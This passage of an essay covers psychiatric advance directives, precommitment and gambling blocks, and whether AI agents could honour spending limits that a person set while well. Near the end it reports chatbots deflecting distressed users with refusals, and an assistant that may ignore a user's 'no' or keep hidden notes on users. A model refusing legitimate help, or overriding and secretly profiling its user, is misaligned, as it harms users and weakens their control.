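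The courts were also slow. Clinicians need legal authorisation before they can use force on the basis of a directive. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that the patient needed treatment at once, but the authorisation didn't come within three days, as it should have. A person can go from well to severely ill in less time than that. Some of the researchers have proposed that the patient's psychiatrist and a trusted person apply together, and that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

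Professionals who have seen this happen are reluctant to spend hours helping the next patient with a directive. Many other professionals have never heard of directives. One patient said staff had presented the idea as new, more than a decade after the law came in.

Germany has no comparable law, so people there had to imagine how self-binding would work. Potthoff and colleagues interviewed six patients, six relatives and five professionals, and held a focus group with five researchers. Van Melle and colleagues, who summarized this and similar studies, report that participants hoped for more autonomy, better relationships with clinicians and less harm, but worried about pressure from others during drafting, misreadings of the text, and instructions so narrow that doctors couldn't adapt.

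Researchers in Bochum and Amsterdam concluded from this work that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, according to Ruhr University Bochum. For a person with savings to lose, their most relevant argument is that social and financial damage often comes before the law allows compulsory treatment. However, the two groups work together, and the Dutch interviewees had chosen directives or had helped someone write one. People who considered a directive and decided against it might weigh the risks differently. The Bochum team has since written a form for Germany and released it with a drafting guide in November 2025, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Template for a psychiatric advance directive published*.

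### What England has promised

Section 44 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* introduces advance choice documents. These are written statements of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission, detention or inpatient treatment, for use if the person later lacks capacity. NHS England and the boards that plan local health services must arrange information about the documents and help with writing them, including a conversation with someone suitably qualified. They must also consider the particular benefits of writing one within 12 months of leaving hospital. Local health boards in Wales have similar duties.

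The duties are loose, since each body makes whatever arrangements it "considers appropriate". The Royal College of Psychiatrists (2026) points out in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* that patients don't get a statutory right to a document, although a parliamentary committee had recommended that right.

Clinicians will have to consider a document but won't have to follow it. A refusal of medication will carry more weight if it meets the legal test for a valid advance decision. To override it outside emergencies, doctors will need a certificate from an independent doctor and a compelling reason, which essentially means that the patient has also refused every alternative, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. A request for treatment won't have similar legal force. If a woman writes "admit me even if I object", her psychiatrist will have to consider this but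 will still need evidence of a risk of serious harm before detaining her. She can't use the document to arrange the early admission that Dutch patients valued.

The documents also cover only matters connected with admission, detention or inpatient treatment. She could probably record who should pay her rent while she is in hospital. The definition would not cover a request to stop her from emptying her savings account while she is still at home and no one has thought about hospital.

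None of this is in force yet. The first commencement regulations covered two other sections, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026). A few provisions started in February, but in July 2026 Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* still had no date for the rest of the Act. NHS Providers, an association of health service trusts, says the first major phase should begin in 2028 and the whole programme may take about a decade. A minister told Parliament in April that a public consultation on the accompanying code of practice would follow in early 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026). King's College London's *Advance Choice Documents Implementation (ACDI)* prematurely states that clinicians "now must have regard" to the documents.

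Hospitals don't need the law to start using advance choice documents, though. The South London and Maudsley trust is already introducing them, and King's College London is studying the results. The study (NCT07284368) is observational rather than randomised, with one group and an expected 374 participants, according to the copy of its registry entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Advance Choice Document Implementation (ACDI)*. The main outcome is the number of detentions and the days people spend in hospital as a result, and the researchers expect to finish in March 2027 (Syfrah, 2025). The Health Research Authority's *ACDI V 1.0* names Claire Henderson as the contact, so the study continues the research that began with her 2004 trial.

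In South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Retrospective controlled study of advance choice document (ACD) creation*, the team will also use hospital records to compare patients who have a document with patients who don't. People who agree to write one may already trust their clinicians more, or be less ill, so they might have had fewer detentions anyway. According to the registry entry, such documents reduce compulsory admissions by 25%. The meta-analysis gives the same figure, but it pooled older trials of related documents, and the English version has not yet been shown to have the same effect.

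### Whose wishes should count?

When a person in crisis rejects what they wrote while well, somebody has to decide which wish to follow. The best-known argument for following the earlier wish is in *Life's Dominion* (1993), by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She opened her mystery novel at random pages, loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and seemed very happy. Dworkin supposes that years earlier she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and asks what her doctors should do.

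Dworkin bases his answer on a distinction between two kinds of interest. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain. They also have critical interests in what they believe makes their whole life good, such as raising their children well or keeping their independence. Dworkin thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around these convictions. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich but can no longer shape her life this way. Her earlier decision therefore stands, because she did not cancel it while she was still capable of autonomy.

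Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people have a clear plan for their whole life, since many take things as they come. People who sign such documents may also misunderstand dementia, and once they are ill they can't change their decision on learning more, as a patient with capacity could. The illness may even alter someone so much that the earlier person has no special authority over the later one. Above all, Dresser thinks doctors should protect the interests of Margo as she is now, alive and contented.

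Dresser's objections are strong in Margo's case but weaker in bipolar disorder. A person who has had four manic episodes knows what the fifth will probably be like. The episode also ends, so the person who signed the directive will recover within weeks or months and have to live with the results. Even someone who cares only about a manic patient's future welfare has a reason to protect his savings, because most of his remaining life will come after the episode.

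Tania Gergel and the psychiatrist Gareth Owen built on these features of the illness in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in bipolar affective disorder* (2015). They argued that when the law does not recognise self-binding, supposedly for the sake of people's autonomy, it denies those who know how much damage mania will do a chance to protect themselves. Under their proposal, the patient and a clinician who knows them well describe in advance how that patient loses the capacity to decide about treatment, so that the clinician can recognise the loss sooner than a stranger could. For one person, the sign might be a sudden certainty that medication has been poisoning them.

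Patients' later approval gives this view some support. Gergel and colleagues note that in a small body of research, a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. But such approval can't settle the matter, because patients who felt wronged may have avoided the researchers, and being glad of the outcome isn't the same as having agreed to the treatment.

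### When the person objects but still has capacity

The hardest case comes early in an episode. Suppose the man with the venture had signed a self-binding directive a year before, asking his psychiatrist to admit him if he sleeps less than four hours on two nights running and starts talking about investments. On the third morning he has done both. He objects to being admitted, and he still has capacity, because he can explain what might go wrong, compare his options and say why he would rather stay at home.

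Dworkin and Dresser would both let him refuse. For Dworkin, he is still capable of autonomy and has now cancelled his earlier decision. Dresser would listen to what he wants now in any case, and she had already criticised the idea of binding psychiatric patients by contract in the 1980s. They would disagree only if he lost capacity.

Gergel and Owen would first carefully assess whether he still has decision-making capacity, using his own description as a guide. If he does, the directive can't take effect yet. This protects his right to change his mind, but it also means he might send the money on the fourth day. How much that matters depends on how quickly he deteriorates and how soon anyone notices.

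Other proposals would bind him sooner. Gergel and colleagues describe four:

- One would apply the directive whether or not he has capacity. People do bind their later selves with mortgages and contracts, but a court will usually order someone who breaks a contract to pay money, and it won't force an adult with capacity to accept medical treatment.
- Another would put his long-term values ahead of the ones he holds while ill. His psychiatrist would then have to decide whether his new enthusiasm is a symptom or a change of heart, and people do sometimes take up new ventures in middle age.
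- A third would act when the risk is high enough. That makes early action easier, but it overrules him for being in danger, which is a different reason from being unable to decide.
- The last treats capacity as a matter of degree, so that a partly impaired refusal could give way to a clear earlier instruction. This fits the way mania builds up, but someone still has to say how much impairment is enough.

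The survey gives little support to the first of these. Most respondents, whichever side they took, seemed to assume that others would step in only once illness had damaged their ability to decide, and they described that change as distinct. Very few worried about a directive taking effect too soon. But they were remembering severe episodes, in which the change may look sharper in hindsight than it did at the time. The Dutch patient who couldn't tell excitement from hypomania was describing the uncertain stage between being well and being ill.

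How much he would lose by being bound also matters. Admission takes away his freedom, and forced medication acts on his body. A short delay on a bank transfer does neither, so he could reasonably accept it on weaker evidence of impairment.

Self-binding is much harder to defend in borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves intense, fast-changing emotions and often self-harm. Some patients ask for compulsory care because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020), Antoinette Lundahl, Gert Helgesson and Niklas Juth reject the arguments for granting such requests. They argue that compulsory care isn't justified when there is serious doubt about whether it helps or whether the patient lacks capacity, and that with these patients there is usually doubt about both. Moods may also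 change within hours and the pattern may last for years, so it is difficult to distinguish a well self who wrote the directive from an ill self who is resisting it.

Suppose a woman with this diagnosis asks staff on Monday evening to keep her in hospital whatever she says later. On Tuesday morning she is calm, understands the risks and wants to go home. Lundahl and colleagues' argument implies that the staff should let her go. She might answer that she has been through this many times and knows how it ends. The same appeal to experience supports self-binding in mania, and it deserves some weight. But she has capacity on both days, so her experience gives the staff a reason to talk to her before she leaves, not to keep her there against her will.

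## Could people set limits on their own agents in advance?

A psychiatric directive helps only if it reaches a clinician who is willing to follow it. An agent receives the request itself when a person in crisis asks for a payment, so it could apply instructions the person wrote while well. Nobody seems to have tested this for mental illness, but economists have studied the idea of limiting one's own future choices since the 1950s, and banks and gambling companies run similar schemes.

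### Why people restrict their own options

Precommitment means restricting one's own later options because one expects to choose badly. The economists Robert Strotz and Thomas Schelling each published an account of it in 1956. Strotz asked why people abandon sensible plans without learning anything new. People value a reward less the further away it is, and Strotz showed that unless this discount grows at a constant rate, their ranking of two rewards can change just because time passes. Someone who expects the change may be better off removing one of the options early.

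Psychologists later used a simple formula for this kind of discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is how much the reward is worth to the person now, A is its full value, D is the number of days until it arrives, and k sets how quickly the value falls. Suppose k is 1, and someone can either spend their money on a night of gambling worth 50 to them or keep it for something worth 100 that comes two days later.

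| Days until the gambling | Gambling is worth | The later reward is worth | The person prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.7 | The later reward |
| 3 | 12.5 | 16.7 | The later reward |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| 0 | 50 | 33.3 | Gambling |

The preference reverses during the last day. If the person has a block on gambling that takes three days to remove, asking to remove it today only lets them gamble three days from now. At that distance they still prefer the later reward, so they have no reason to ask.

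Mania is harder to handle because it changes what the person wants for weeks, not only when the temptation is close. A delay that stops an urge can therefore fail during a manic episode. If the man who wants to send his savings to a stranger values the venture at 300 instead of 50, it is still worth 75 to him from three days away, so he will ask for the block's removal and wait.

Schelling studied how one side in a negotiation can gain by visibly giving up an option. A general who burns the bridge behind his army makes his threat to stand and fight more believable. Schelling later applied the idea to self-control, but the bargaining version matters here because people in crisis often have someone pressuring them. A stranger who wants money tonight has less reason to keep pressing if both people know the agent can't send it before Saturday.

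People who restrict themselves have to anticipate the problem, and they can misjudge it. In a trial in the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a goal they had set, and 28% opened one. After a year, bank savings had grown by about 80% more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. But when Anett John studied another savings product there, 55% of the people who took it up defaulted and lost money. Many seem to have known that they lacked self-control but underestimated how much. A limit that people set in case of illness should therefore block or delay an action without fining them, since they may already be in debt.

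### Gambling blocks and self-exclusion

Monzo and Starling, two British app-based banks, introduced gambling blocks in 2018, and most large British banks now have one. As soon as a customer turns the block on in the app, the bank starts declining card payments that carry the code card networks use for betting. To turn it off, the customer usually has to wait 48 or 72 hours, and Monzo also makes them speak to its staff first.

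Britain's rules on deposit limits at gambling sites also make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. A customer can lower their limit immediately, but an increase takes effect only if the customer confirms it after 24 hours. Someone who asks for a higher limit at midnight and then forgets about it keeps the lower one.

GAMSTOP, Britain's national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, goes further. People can exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years, and they can't cancel early. After that, the exclusion continues until they ask to end it. Every online gambling company with a British licence has had to take part since 2020. More than half a million people had registered by 2025, so a binding limit can attract many people when it deals with a problem they recognise.

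The evidence on effects is weaker. In Monzo's early figures, gambling payments fell by about 70% among people using its block, but a customer could have moved some of that spending to another bank. The blocks also don't stop cash gambling or many payments that go through another service. GAMSTOP doesn't cover unlicensed foreign sites, and some of these advertise to people who have excluded themselves.

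Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff surveyed online gamblers in Sweden, which has a similar national register. Among those who had excluded themselves, 38% said they had gambled anyway, most often at online casinos. Only about 7% of the sample had ever used the register, so the 38% figure is based on roughly 70 people.

Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people up to ten years after they had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos. Half of those who tried to get back in succeeded. Most participants had still cut down on gambling, which the researchers attributed more to enrolling in the ban than to its enforcement. The team had tried to reach 419 people, and those doing badly may have been harder to find. People who enrolled had also decided to change, so they might have gambled less without any ban. The benefit may therefore not carry over to someone with bipolar disorder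 who limits their agent to prepare for a future episode but doesn't plan to change anything now.

### What agents offered in late 2026

A user could presumably use the Custom Rules in OpenAI's dots to forbid payments to strangers. But OpenAI presents the feature as part of keeping the user in control, and it doesn't seem to have announced any delay before the user can change or delete a rule. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the dot does on its own, can change its direction as it works and can pause it at any time. These controls help when an agent is making a mistake, but they offer little protection to someone who can delete their own rule while their judgment is impaired.

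ChatGPT Wallet has no spending limits yet, and the ones OpenAI plans would probably restrict only the agent, unlike a gambling block, which restricts the customer. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes OpenAI as saying that users would set the limits to "pre-approve those purchases". If a purchase went over the limit, the agent would presumably ask the user, who could still approve it.

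The closest thing to protection for a person in crisis is an optional feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can name another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds signs that the user may be seriously considering self-harm, ChatGPT shows the user a notice that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers are also worried, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason, without chat details, and asks them to check in.

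The feature wouldn't help in either of the cases of impaired judgment used in these sections. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes suicide as the only ground for an alert, and the manic man isn't suicidal. The depressed woman who asks her agent to erase her photographs may be, but she doesn't say so. An alert also doesn't stop payments or deletions. The feature is only for personal accounts, each limited to one contact, and OpenAI warns users not to rely on it as an emergency service.

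Users can remove their contact at any time, so the feature doesn't bind them either. Someone warned that an alert may follow could go straight to the settings and remove the contact. It isn't clear whether doing this during the review would stop the alert.

| Limit | What it restricts | Can the user lift it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank gambling block | Card payments to gambling companies | No, usually after 48 or 72 hours |
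| GAMSTOP | Accounts with licensed online gambling companies | No, not before the chosen period ends |
| Custom Rules in dots | What the dot does | Apparently yes |
| App permissions in ChatGPT | When ChatGPT reads or acts in connected apps | Yes, in a personal account |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Purchases without the user's approval | There is no spending limit to lift yet |
| Trusted contact in ChatGPT | Nothing, because it only alerts someone | Yes |

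On workplace accounts, by contrast, a user's app permissions don't override the workspace's policies, as OpenAI explains, and an administrator can keep dots switched off for a whole company. OpenAI has therefore already built limits that users can't remove, but it built them for employers. A delay would be a gentler limit, because the user would still decide.

### An illustration: one man's advance instruction

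The following instruction is invented, and no current product is known to support all of it. The man with the £40,000 in savings writes it in a calm month, a year before the night in question. He has had two manic episodes, and the longer one lasted nearly four weeks.

> This instruction covers any payment of more than £500 to someone I haven't paid before, and smaller payments to new people once they add up to £1,000 in a week. It also covers new loans and opening an account to get round these rules, but not my usual rent, bills, food, medicine or travel. It applies if I order such a payment between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., or if I have used the agent after 2 a.m. on two of the last three nights. The agent must then pause the payment, tell me why, and save a copy of my order and anything the other person sent me about it. It must also message my sister to say that a payment is on hold and ask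 her to ring me, without giving the amount or the name. After 28 days, the agent asks me, in the daytime, whether I still want to pay, and cancels the order if I don't answer within a week. My sister can release a payment early if I ask her to, but she can't block one, extend a hold or read my messages, and I can remove her at once. I can make this instruction stricter immediately. I can cancel or loosen it whenever I like, but the change takes effect after 72 hours, and only if I confirm it then, between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Every six months, and after any episode, the agent shows me each hold and asks whether the rules still suit me. The instruction ends after a year unless I renew it.

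The second paragraph only requires the agent to check the time, the amount and the payee, not to diagnose him. The message to his sister reports a plain fact, that a payment is on hold, so nobody has to read his conversations to decide whether to send it. The agent's software would have to enforce the rules, because he might talk the model out of them.

Suppose he orders the £40,000 transfer at 3 a.m. on a Wednesday. The agent pauses it and messages his sister. He is furious and cancels the whole advance instruction at 3.01. The 72-hour wait ends early on Saturday, but he can't confirm until 10 a.m., so the money stays in his account for at least 79 hours. If he confirms, the money leaves more than two weeks before he recovers.

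The 28-day hold therefore protects him fully only if he doesn't persist. If he complains on Wednesday but is absorbed in something else by Saturday, he recovers a week before the hold ends. If he persists, his sister and perhaps a doctor have three days to reach him. He could instead choose a 30-day wait for cancelling. That would cover this episode, but if he bought a flat while well and had forgotten to exempt the solicitor, he might be stuck for a month.

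He can also make the rules stricter immediately, which carries a small risk. During an episode, he might decide that his landlord is a spy and forbid all rent payments. After recovering, he would have to wait 72 hours to lift the ban. This is another reason to keep the wait short.

### Getting round the limit

He can get around the instruction by opening his banking app and sending the money himself, or by installing an agent that doesn't have it. Judging by the Swedish and Missouri figures, many people would probably try something like this. GAMSTOP works as well as it does because one registration covers every licensed company, whereas an instruction in a dot applies only to that dot.

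The best reply is to set the limit at his bank. If the bank held large payments to new payees for 72 hours at his own request, the hold would apply whichever app or agent sent the order. The agent could help him set this up while he is well. Even a limit on the agent alone removes the easiest way to send the money, and the message to his sister goes out before he has found another way.

However, banks can recognise gambling companies by their merchant code, while no code identifies a stranger's business venture. A bank would have to agree to hold all large payments to new payees, including the deposit on a car, for a reason other than suspected fraud. The person may also have accounts at several banks. A shared register could bind every bank and agent company, but it would in effect be a list of people who expect to become mentally ill, and some of the companies using it would also want to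 sell things to those people.

### Real emergencies

The instruction could also block an urgent payment. At 2 a.m., for example, a hospital abroad might require £2,000 before it treats his daughter. He can list exceptions in advance, and he can ask his sister to release the payment within minutes. If she doesn't answer, he can still pay through his bank's app.

That last option also lets him evade the limit. Moving the hold to the bank would prevent this and make the instruction much stronger against the venture, but also much more dangerous when he needs to pay the hospital bill. The agent can't safely let a payment through whenever he says it is an emergency, because a manic man may sincerely believe that the venture will collapse by morning, and fraudsters routinely tell people to hurry. The £500 threshold and the sister's involvement reduce the number of bad outcomes but can't eliminate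 them.

The leaving-home case shows why the list of actions should be short. If the woman had earlier told her agent to wait 72 hours before closing accounts or deleting data, her violent partner could still see her location history while she fled. An instruction covering only payments to strangers wouldn't delay that deletion, but it could delay the deposit on a room. She would need to have exempted payments for somewhere to stay, and few people think of that before they need it.

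### Controlling relatives

Her partner is also someone who might write an instruction for her. He knows her passwords, so he could name himself as the contact, apply the instruction to every payment over £20 and receive a message whenever she tried to move money. To an outsider, this could look like a caring arrangement for a woman with a history of depression.

Several safeguards would make this harder. The agent could require her face or fingerprint to create an instruction, then ask her again a week later, when he might not be in the room. The contact should learn as little as possible and have no power to block anything, as in the illustration. She should be able to remove him immediately, without his being told, even though the hold on payments takes 72 hours to lift. The contact and the delay pose different risks and need different rules, though most schemes treat the limit as one thing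 to be switched on or off.

A man who stands over her while she scans her fingerprint can defeat all of this. The safeguard also makes the instruction less useful to the person it was meant to help, because the man in the manic episode can remove his sister as a contact at 3.01 a.m. too. She will already have the first message, but she won't get a second. Letting each user choose how quickly they can remove a contact wouldn't solve the problem, because a frightened woman would choose whatever her partner told her to.

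### Who would set one up

Most people probably wouldn't set limits on their own agents in advance. Studies of commitment contracts, in which people accept a penalty for missing a goal of their own, typically find that 10–30% of those offered one take it up. People who express interest in a limit also may not act on it. In a survey that Fredrick Vars and colleagues published in 2017, 46% of 200 psychiatric patients in Alabama said they would add themselves to a list that bars shops from selling them guns. Washington, Virginia and Utah have since created such lists, but few people have joined them.

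Help with writing the instructions makes a large difference, as it did with psychiatric directives. Someone who has just recovered from an episode and is going through the parcels and bank statements may be much more willing to write an instruction than they were when they set up the agent. A nurse or debt adviser could help them write it in half an hour. The agent's developer could supply a short template with sensible amounts, because with a blank box, people would have to foresee every detail of their own illness.

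Low uptake also matters less if the people who sign up are those at most risk. Suppose that 100 people with recurring mania each have an episode in which they order a ruinous payment. If 20 of them have an instruction and 38% of those get round it, as in the Swedish survey, about 12 payments are still on hold the next morning. If half of those 12 people drop the idea within 72 hours or listen to a relative, the instruction prevents about six ruinous payments. The figure of half is a guess, but preventing six in 100 would be worthwhile for a feature that costs little to build.

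The other 94 include people who declined and people who persisted. People in their first episode would fare worst, because nobody sets a limit against an illness they have never had. Most of the patients with chatbot-related psychosis in the medical-centre study were in their first episode.

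## How should an agent weigh protection against the user's right to decide?

Most people in a crisis won't have written an advance instruction, so their agent can rely only on the order, its information about them and its developer's rules. If the man in the manic episode has left no instruction and tells his agent to send his savings to a stranger, the agent can obey, slow him down or refuse. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about when anyone may slow down or stop an adult for their own good.

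### Mill's bridge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes that an act is paternalistic when someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they think the person will be better off. By this definition, a hold that the man arranged while well is arguably not paternalistic, since he consented to it, but a hold that his agent's developer imposes for the man's own good is.

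In the best-known example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks others should warn him and then let him cross, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that stops them from thinking properly.

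The stranger's venture might succeed, just as someone might cross Mill's risky bridge safely, so a warning would normally be enough. The only case for doing more is Mill's exception for people who cannot fully reflect on what they are doing. A man who has barely slept for four nights fits that exception well, but so does someone who has just fallen in love, and Mill's passage contains no test for telling them apart.

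*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written principles, includes a principle very close to Mill's. The model should point out risks the user may not have considered, then respect their choice, because the user has to live with the consequences. The principle makes an exception for genuinely harmful conduct but not for the user's state of mind.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exception into a general theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice only because it may not be the person's own informed and voluntary choice. He rejected hard paternalism, which means interfering with an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. A soft paternalist may hold the man back from the bridge long enough to find out whether he knows it is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist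 must let him go, even if he means to die, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still hold him back.

Feinberg also thought a choice should have to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. By this standard, a drunk user may be sober enough to order a pizza but not to cash in a pension. An agent therefore has good reason to consider an action's reversibility class together with any doubts about the user's judgment.

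Soft paternalism supports a delay much better than a refusal, because the aim is to find out whether the man means what he asked for. If, by Saturday, he has slept and talked with his sister and still wants to make the payment, that is evidence that he does. A delay lacks this justification if nothing that happens during it could change anyone's mind about his order.

Finding out what he "really" wants is harder than finding out whether he knows about a broken bridge. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between judging a choice by the person's own values and judging it by an outside standard. If the man has spent years saving for his old age, the transfer is a mistake by his own standard. If the only objection is that sensible people don't put everything into one venture, that objection applies an outside standard. An agent with months of his messages may have evidence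 about his values, and it should rely on that evidence rather than on its developer's idea of prudence. But Ben-Moshe's internal standard includes a person's "true" or "ideal" self, and a developer could easily imagine an ideal self that agrees with the developer.

### The disability-rights objection

Some disability-rights advocates reject any assessment of whether a person is fit to decide. Their legal argument relies mainly on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and make decisions with legal effect, such as signing a contract. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* explains that since Roman times the law has reserved this power for people with a certain level of mental ability.

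The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, wants to end that. Its *General comment No. 1 (2014)* describes three grounds on which states take away people's legal capacity: a diagnosis, the bad consequences of a decision, or a finding that the person can't understand or weigh the relevant information. An agent could likewise block the payment because the man has bipolar disorder, because it would ruin him, or because his messages suggest that he can't weigh the risk.

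The Committee rejects all three. It objects to the last, which English courts use, because people apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way and because the tests presume that an assessor can accurately judge how someone's mind is working. The second objection is especially strong against software, given how many false alarms a detector would produce.

The Committee wants states to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making. A supporter may explain the choice, help the person think it through or pass on their answer, but the person still decides. If significant efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences rather than their supposed best interests. The Committee insists on "the right to take risks and make mistakes". It also wants states to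 stop private parties from interfering with people's legal capacity, and a government could one day apply that to companies that make agents.

In 2018 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities widened its definition of substitute decision-making by changing an "and" to an "or". A system previously had to have all three listed features, but now one seems to be enough. One of these features is basing decisions on a person's objective best interests. An agent that cancelled a payment because its developer thought this best for the user would come uncomfortably close to meeting the definition, although the Committee was writing about legal systems such as guardianship.

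The man's advance instruction from the previous section fits this view fairly well. The Committee supports planning ahead and says the person should decide when a directive starts and stops applying, without an assessment of their capacity. His instruction meets that condition. But the Committee also says others must respect a person's autonomy during a crisis. When he cancels the instruction at 3.01 a.m., supporters of the Committee's view could disagree about whether the agent may still make him wait 72 hours.

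*Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (Craigie, Bach and colleagues, 2019) reports a panel discussion in which Arlene Kanter, a law professor, suggests another way to avoid discrimination. She argues for laws that allow intervention in some emergencies but apply to everyone, disabled or not. An agent could similarly delay every very large night-time payment to a new payee, whoever orders it. This would treat people with a diagnosis the same as everyone else, but would inconvenience far more people.

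### The reply from those who defend capacity tests

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, co-author of the four-part account of decision-making capacity, thinks the Committee's reading would abandon people when they most need help. In *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2016), he points out that relatives could no longer step in when someone in a manic episode is spending a lifetime's savings. He also denies that capacity tests are discriminatory in themselves. Refusing to hire a capable worker because of race is discrimination, since race is irrelevant to the job, but the ability to make a financial decision is relevant to who should make it. Appelbaum admits that the convention's drafters probably did intend the strict reading.

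Scott Kim, who works on bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health, made a more basic objection on the same panel. He described a delirious patient who refuses life-saving treatment because she thinks her doctors are impostors. If she can't make the decision, other people choose how to interpret her wishes, even if they call the result her own supported decision. Similarly, the developer of an agent that obeys every order has decided that a message sent at 3 a.m. counts as the user's decision, so the agent isn't neutral.

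Another panellist, Graham Morgan, has a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia and has been under a compulsory treatment order in the community for years. During that time he has bought a house, got divorced and signed a book contract. The state overrules him only about medication, and he thinks this is right because he believes he would have died otherwise. He also cites a 2015 report by HUG, a group for users of mental health services in the Scottish Highlands. Of the members it spoke to, 99% thought people could lose the capacity to make decisions when ill, and 87% thought compulsory treatment was needed in some circumstances.

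These are the views of one regional group, and other people with first-hand experience disagree strongly. ENUSP (2019), a European network of psychiatric users and survivors, objected in an open letter to an editorial in which Appelbaum advised governments to ignore the convention when it conflicted with common sense.

Courts and legislatures around the world still use capacity tests, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Why has the challenge to mental capacity associated with the CRPD Committee*, which also describes a subtle shift in the Committee's attitude to capacity. The Committee still makes its main demand, though. In 2025 it asked North Korea to abolish all forms of substituted decision-making, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

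Most of this dispute is about guardianship and forced treatment, which are far more serious than a three-day wait for a payment. The two sides also agree on the first step. Kim wants assessors to test capacity as rarely as possible and to support the person whenever they do. So before an agent delays anything, it should explain the risk clearly and offer help with the decision. The two sides disagree when the man understands the risk and still insists. The Committee would have the agent pay. Appelbaum would ask whether the man can apply the risk to himself, which an agent can't reliably judge. A short delay based on the order itself is a reasonable compromise, though neither would be fully satisfied.

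### Helping people instead of avoiding them

Fear of a lawsuit may give an agent's developer a less admirable reason to refuse an order. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that this fear already shapes some chatbots. These systems readily answer a question about feeling less sad but respond to a more dangerous one with a refusal or a standard referral to a helpline. This may leave people with no other source of help. A teenager who mentions their distress for the first time may take the stock reply as a rejection and never bring it up again.

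The article proposes modelling chatbots on community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders trained to notice a crisis, calm the person and connect them to care. A chatbot built this way would ask directly about the danger and keep talking while it looked for help the person could realistically use. It might help them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. It would be open about its limits and about privacy, and would recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. To make this less risky for developers, governments might protect them from liability if they follow agreed guidelines.

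This opinion article doesn't test the design. Several of its authors disclose that they were Microsoft employees, and Microsoft would benefit from the protection they suggest. But the criticism of avoidance seems sound, and it applies to agents too. An agent could refuse every order from anyone who sounds distressed, or it could ask for one more confirmation, record the "yes" and go ahead, so that its developer can later show that the user approved. Either would protect the developer and do little for the depressed woman.

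An agent acting like a community helper would ask her whether she was thinking of ending her life, offer to help her reach someone, and continue with useful jobs such as paying an overdue bill. But Kaveladze and colleagues write about conversation, so their principles don't settle what the agent should do with the photographs.

### Why an agent is unlike a passer-by

Unlike Mill's passer-by, who meets one man at a bridge, a developer sets a rule for everyone who uses its agent. Suppose ten million people each give an agent one order a day, and it delays one order in a thousand, or 10,000 a day. If 6% of the delayed orders don't reflect what the person would want when well, the other 9,400 come from people who meant what they said. These mistaken delays would also affect the same people repeatedly, such as nurses who do their banking after a night shift.

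Those who set the rule can be wrong in ways they don't notice. Rizzo and Whitman argue in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) that would-be protectors lack information that the person has. The man may know things about the venture that he has never told his agent. Glaeser adds in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) that the people who intervene are fallible too. But if the developer publishes a rule that applies to millions, outsiders can test it and demand changes, which they can't do with a bank clerk's hunch.

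A user also needs some way to challenge a delay. Morgan can appeal against his treatment order with help from an advocate and a lawyer, but an agent's user may have only a settings menu. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of agentic assistants and companions, found that a user's "no" ranged from binding to advisory. In one assistant, GAIA, only an instruction in the model's prompt stops it from repeating an offer the user has turned down, so a model that ignores the instruction can ask again. Some systems write a note about the relationship that may affect how the agent later treats the user, and the study found no code that would show the user this note. Such a note could record a man's objection to a delay as a further sign of mania. He should be able to see any such note and to reach a person who can lift the delay within hours.

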